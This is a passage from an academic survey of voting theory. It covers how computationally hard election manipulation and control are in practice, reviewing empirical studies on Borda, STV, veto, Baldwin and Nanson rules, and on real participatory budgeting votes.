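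A small change to the points makes the problem hard again. Suppose first place earns three points, second place one and last place none. The honest voters again put Cleo in the middle, with 40 ranking the candidates Ada, Cleo, Ben and 40 ranking them Ben, Cleo, Ada. Ada and Ben then have 120 points each and Cleo has 80. Manipulators with weights 6, 4, 4 and 2 can raise Cleo to 128 by ranking her first, but their second-place votes also give her rivals 16 points in total. Cleo wins or ties only if each rival gets exactly eight of these, so the manipulators have to split their weight equally, which is the Partition problem.

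All the ballots in the earlier STV example, in which the coalition had to give half its weight to Ada, already fit a line with Ada on the left, Ben in the middle and Cleo on the right.

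## Experiments on real and random elections

The hardness proofs use artificial elections, with ties and near-ties in exactly the right places, and real voters may never produce such an election. In 2011, Walsh reviewed the evidence for this objection to worst-case proofs. Much of it comes from programs that try to manipulate elections and record how long that takes.

Suppose n honest voters choose independently and no candidate is generally more popular than the others. The gaps between the candidates' totals then tend to be around √n. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, describes results by Procaccia and Rosenschein, and by Xia and Conitzer, for many common rules. A coalition much smaller than √n can hardly ever change the result, while a much larger one nearly always can, often with a simple greedy method. The hard cases are therefore most likely to be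 among coalitions of around √n voters, or roughly 100 when there are 10,000 honest voters.

### Splitting weights

Walsh tested these doubtful cases in weighted veto elections with three candidates, where the coalition may have to solve Partition. He ran 10,000 elections for each setting, with random weights for all voters and random vetoes from the honest ones. A standard number-partitioning program settled every election with little search, even when the coalition's size was close to √n. A coalition of that size could elect a chosen candidate about three quarters of the time.

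Hard cases are rare here because the coalition has to split its vetoes carefully only when its total weight is barely enough. Suppose Cleo needs her two rivals to receive further vetoes worth 40 in total. A coalition with a total weight of 30 can't succeed, and one with 90 can usually succeed with a rough split. When votes are random, a coalition large enough to matter usually has a weight well above or well below what it needs.

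Walsh then deliberately built hard elections. Every honest voter vetoed Cleo, and the coalition had exactly twice their total weight, so it had to split its weight exactly in half, as in the Partition proof. The search grew sharply when the weights had about as many binary digits as the coalition had members. But adding one voter who vetoed at random, with a weight similar to a manipulator's, made the problem easy again. Independent random votes would therefore almost never produce these hard elections. A parliament whose parties vote as blocs might resemble one more closely.

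### A lone manipulator under STV

Manipulating STV is NP-hard even for one manipulator, so it should be a harder test. The program in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* runs the count round by round and checks whether the manipulator's ballot could save the candidate about to be eliminated. If it couldn't, the program goes on to the next round. If it could, the program tries both leaving her ballot free and using it to save that candidate, which commits the ballot until the candidate is eliminated. In the election from the hardness proof, every team creates such a choice.

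With 128 candidates and 128 voters who ranked them at random, the new program took 177 seconds on average to find a winning ballot or prove that there was none. The older algorithm, whose running time for m candidates grows as 1.62^m in the worst case, took 6,538 seconds. For 128 candidates, 1.62^m is more than 10²⁶, but the new program needed about 159,000 steps. With 64 candidates and 64 voters it needed fewer than 1,000, so the work grew by about 8 per cent for each added candidate and voter.

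Walsh found similar results for votes that resembled one another, and for votes based on two real decisions. In one, ten teams of scientists ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft. The other was a vote by a university hiring committee. The real data are weaker evidence than they seem, because he made the larger elections by reusing the same few rankings and duplicating candidates.

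The search was longest when there were many voters and many candidates, but a lone manipulator then had very little chance of changing the result. A coalition has more chance, but Walsh (2009), in *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote*, tested only coalitions whose members all cast the same ballot. Those tests miss attacks like the one in the three-candidate STV example, where half the coalition had to support Cleo's rival. Walsh left open whether manipulation by a coalition is hard in practice.

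Indirect evidence also suggests that hard cases are rare. In many NP-hard problems, the hardest instances occur where the chance of a solution drops abruptly from nearly one to nearly zero. Walsh found that for veto and STV, the chance that a coalition can manipulate the election changes only gradually as the coalition grows. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) proved that the change is gradual for a broad class of rules that includes both, provided that votes are drawn independently from the same distribution. Gradual changes often go with easy problems, but they don't guarantee that a problem is easy.

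### Why Borda gives way

Under Borda, a coalition can avoid the hard cases by recruiting one more member. A greedy method called Reverse fills in one ballot at a time, ranking the beneficiary first and then the other candidates in order of current score, lowest first. Zuckerman and colleagues proved that it needs at most one more manipulator than the minimum, so the NP-hard part is only deciding whether the coalition can succeed without that extra member.

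In the nine-candidate election built from Permutation Sum, two manipulators couldn't elect Cleo because they had no points to spare, but three can do it easily. The third gives Cleo eight more points, which raises the limit of each of the other eight candidates by eight, or 64 in total. The third ballot gives those candidates only 28 points, so the coalition now has 36 points to spare. All three manipulators rank Cleo first, Dan second and Ada last. Two of them rank the other six candidates in opposite orders, so each gets seven points, and the third can rank those six in any order. None of the six gets more than 13 points from the coalition, and the lowest limit among them is now 13.

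Davies and colleagues designed a better method, Average Fit, which pools the scores from all the ballots instead of filling in the ballots one at a time. At each step, it works out how many points each rival can still gain without overtaking the manipulators' candidate, and divides that by the number of scores the rival has yet to receive. It then picks the rival with the highest result and gives it the largest remaining score that fits. The method can ignore which ballot each score comes from because the manipulators can always arrange the scores into valid ballots afterwards.

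The tests used elections with 4 to 128 candidates and 4 to 128 honest voters. In each election, the votes were either independent and random or drawn from an *urn model*, in which each vote makes later voters more likely to cast the same one. Average Fit found the smallest possible coalition in 98.7 per cent of the elections with independent votes and 99.7 per cent of the urn elections, while Reverse did so in about three quarters of each.

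Davies and colleagues checked the answers with an exact solver, which finished within an hour in all but 178 of about 64,000 elections, so even finding the true minimum was usually feasible. But random elections can easily miss the tight limits that make Borda hard, just as the random tests by Guo and colleagues missed the error in their method.

### Why elimination rules resist more

The same methods did much worse under Nanson's and Baldwin's rules, which eliminate candidates by their Borda scores. The table shows how often each method found the smallest possible coalition in elections with five candidates and five honest voters.

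| Rule | Average Fit, independent votes | Average Fit, urn votes | Reverse, independent votes | Reverse, urn votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 99.8% | 99.9% | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| Nanson | 78.0% | 79.8% | 74.6% | 78.1% |
| Baldwin | 75.8% | 77.3% | 74.4% | 75.1% |

Both methods are designed to keep every rival's total low, which is all that matters under Borda. Under an elimination rule, the order in which rivals are eliminated also matters. Davies and colleagues give a Baldwin election that we can scale to seven candidates and 420 honest voters. A coalition of 180 can elect Cleo if all its members rank her first and her rivals in the same well-chosen order. The rival they rank last has fewer points than Cleo and is eliminated. That elimination takes more points from the next-weakest rival than from Cleo, so that rival is eliminated next. This continues until Cleo ties in the final round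 and wins the tie-break.

Reverse instead keeps the six rivals' scores level, so Cleo stays in last place until she has caught up with all of them, which takes at least 280 manipulators. The gap grows in proportion to the number of honest voters, so Reverse's guarantee for Borda doesn't carry over to Baldwin.

The table measures how well these methods work, not how hard the rules are to attack. When a method missed the smallest coalition, Davies and colleagues found it by exhaustive search. They also tested elections with up to 128 candidates, but there they had no true minimum to compare with. Elimination rules seem to resist simple methods better than Borda does, though Walsh's STV program shows that a more careful search can succeed where a greedy one fails.

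Manipulators may also know too little about the other votes to manipulate successfully. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 neural networks to cast a single strategic ballot in random elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks received only partial information, such as each candidate's number of first-place votes. They learned to manipulate Borda profitably but had little success with instant runoff, even though a manipulator who knew every vote could often gain under it. Six candidates allow only 720 possible ballots, so the number of ballots to check was not the obstacle.

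Two Condorcet rules, Split Cycle and Minimax (also called maximin), resisted manipulation best overall. Yet a lone, fully informed voter can manipulate maximin with the 1989 greedy method. A rule's resistance to poorly informed voters can therefore be quite different from the computational difficulty of manipulating it.

### Choosing which candidates to remove or add

Choosing a set of candidates has been harder for programs than arranging points, but I know of no study that compares the two on the same votes with equally good methods.

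Theory gives some reason to expect a difference. A Borda coalition can avoid the hard cases by adding one member, but an organiser under plurality can't avoid them by allowing a few extra deletions, because even approximating the smallest set of deletions is hard.

*Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (Rothe and Schend, 2012) reports the first experiments on NP-hard control problems. Rothe and Schend generated elections with 4 to 128 candidates and 4 to 128 voters, 500 for each combination of sizes. In half of the tests, the votes were independent. In the others, about a third of the voters shared one ranking, another third shared a second, and the rest voted at random. The program tried one set after another, starting with the most promising, for up to ten minutes.

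Under plurality, the program ran out of time in 50 per cent of the independent elections when adding candidates to make someone win, and in 37 per cent when deleting them. When it added candidates to stop someone from winning, it ran out of time in 7 per cent. These timeouts reflect the limits of the method more than the difficulty of the problem. Under fallback voting, which combines approval with rankings, the program settled all 500 independent elections with 16 candidates and eight voters when adding candidates to make someone win. With 32 candidates and eight voters, it ran out of time in 477 of 500. An unfinished search doesn't show whether an attack exists, although Rothe and Schend suspect that most of the unsettled elections of this kind had none.

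Integer programming does much better on real votes. In *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming*, Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann (2014) used a commercial solver on 627 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public library of elections, competitions and surveys. For plurality, the solver found the smallest successful set of deletions in every case, taking under a second in 613 of them.

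Most of these elections, however, were too small to be a serious test. Of these, 523 had fewer than ten candidates, so an organiser could try every possible set (at most 256). The 21 elections with 100 to 199 candidates had only four or five voters each, and plurality deletion is easy with so few voters. The slowest case, with ten candidates and 5,000 voters, took 324 seconds, but a program could have checked all 512 sets much faster. The solver was slow because its integer program grew with the number of voters.

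Running time also depended on the voting rule. Bucklin voting counts the top place on every ballot, then the top two, and so on until some candidate appears in those places on more than half of the ballots. Choosing which candidates to delete under this rule took the solver up to eight and a half hours, mainly because the integer program needed many more unknowns. Choosing which *voters* to delete was much easier in a test with Borda-like scores, taking at most 3.5 seconds on any of 331 real data sets, the largest of which had 299,664 voters.

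### How close did losing projects come?

In 2026, Faliszewski and colleagues ran a larger test on 543 real city votes on participatory budgeting, with up to 160 projects and 90,494 voters. For each losing project, they tried deleting every set of one, two or three other projects, which is nearly 683,000 sets in the election with the most projects.

| Rule | Losing projects that three or fewer deletions could fund |
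|---|---|
| Most approvals first | 47% |
| Phragmén | 43% |
| Equal Shares | 40% |
| Most approvals per unit of cost first | 37% |

Trying all these sets took 38,000 hours of processor time for Phragmén and 900 hours for the two rules that go through the projects in a fixed order. Those two rules also allow the shortcut of recording how much money each set of deletions would leave. With it, Faliszewski and colleagues found the smallest successful set of any size for every losing project in under 51 minutes. Phragmén doesn't allow this shortcut. If three deletions can't save a project under Phragmén, it might need four or many more, and trying every set of four in the largest election would mean checking another 26 million sets.

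The smallest set can also mislead about how close a project came to being funded, because it may contain the projects least likely to drop out. So Faliszewski and colleagues also calculated each losing project's chance of being funded if projects were removed at random. In a 2019 vote in Ursynów, a district of Warsaw, one project had almost no chance under the most-approvals rule unless one particular rival was among those removed. Under Phragmén, another loser's strongest rivals included a project that had itself lost. Deleting only the winners ahead of a project may therefore not be enough, since another loser may be funded first.
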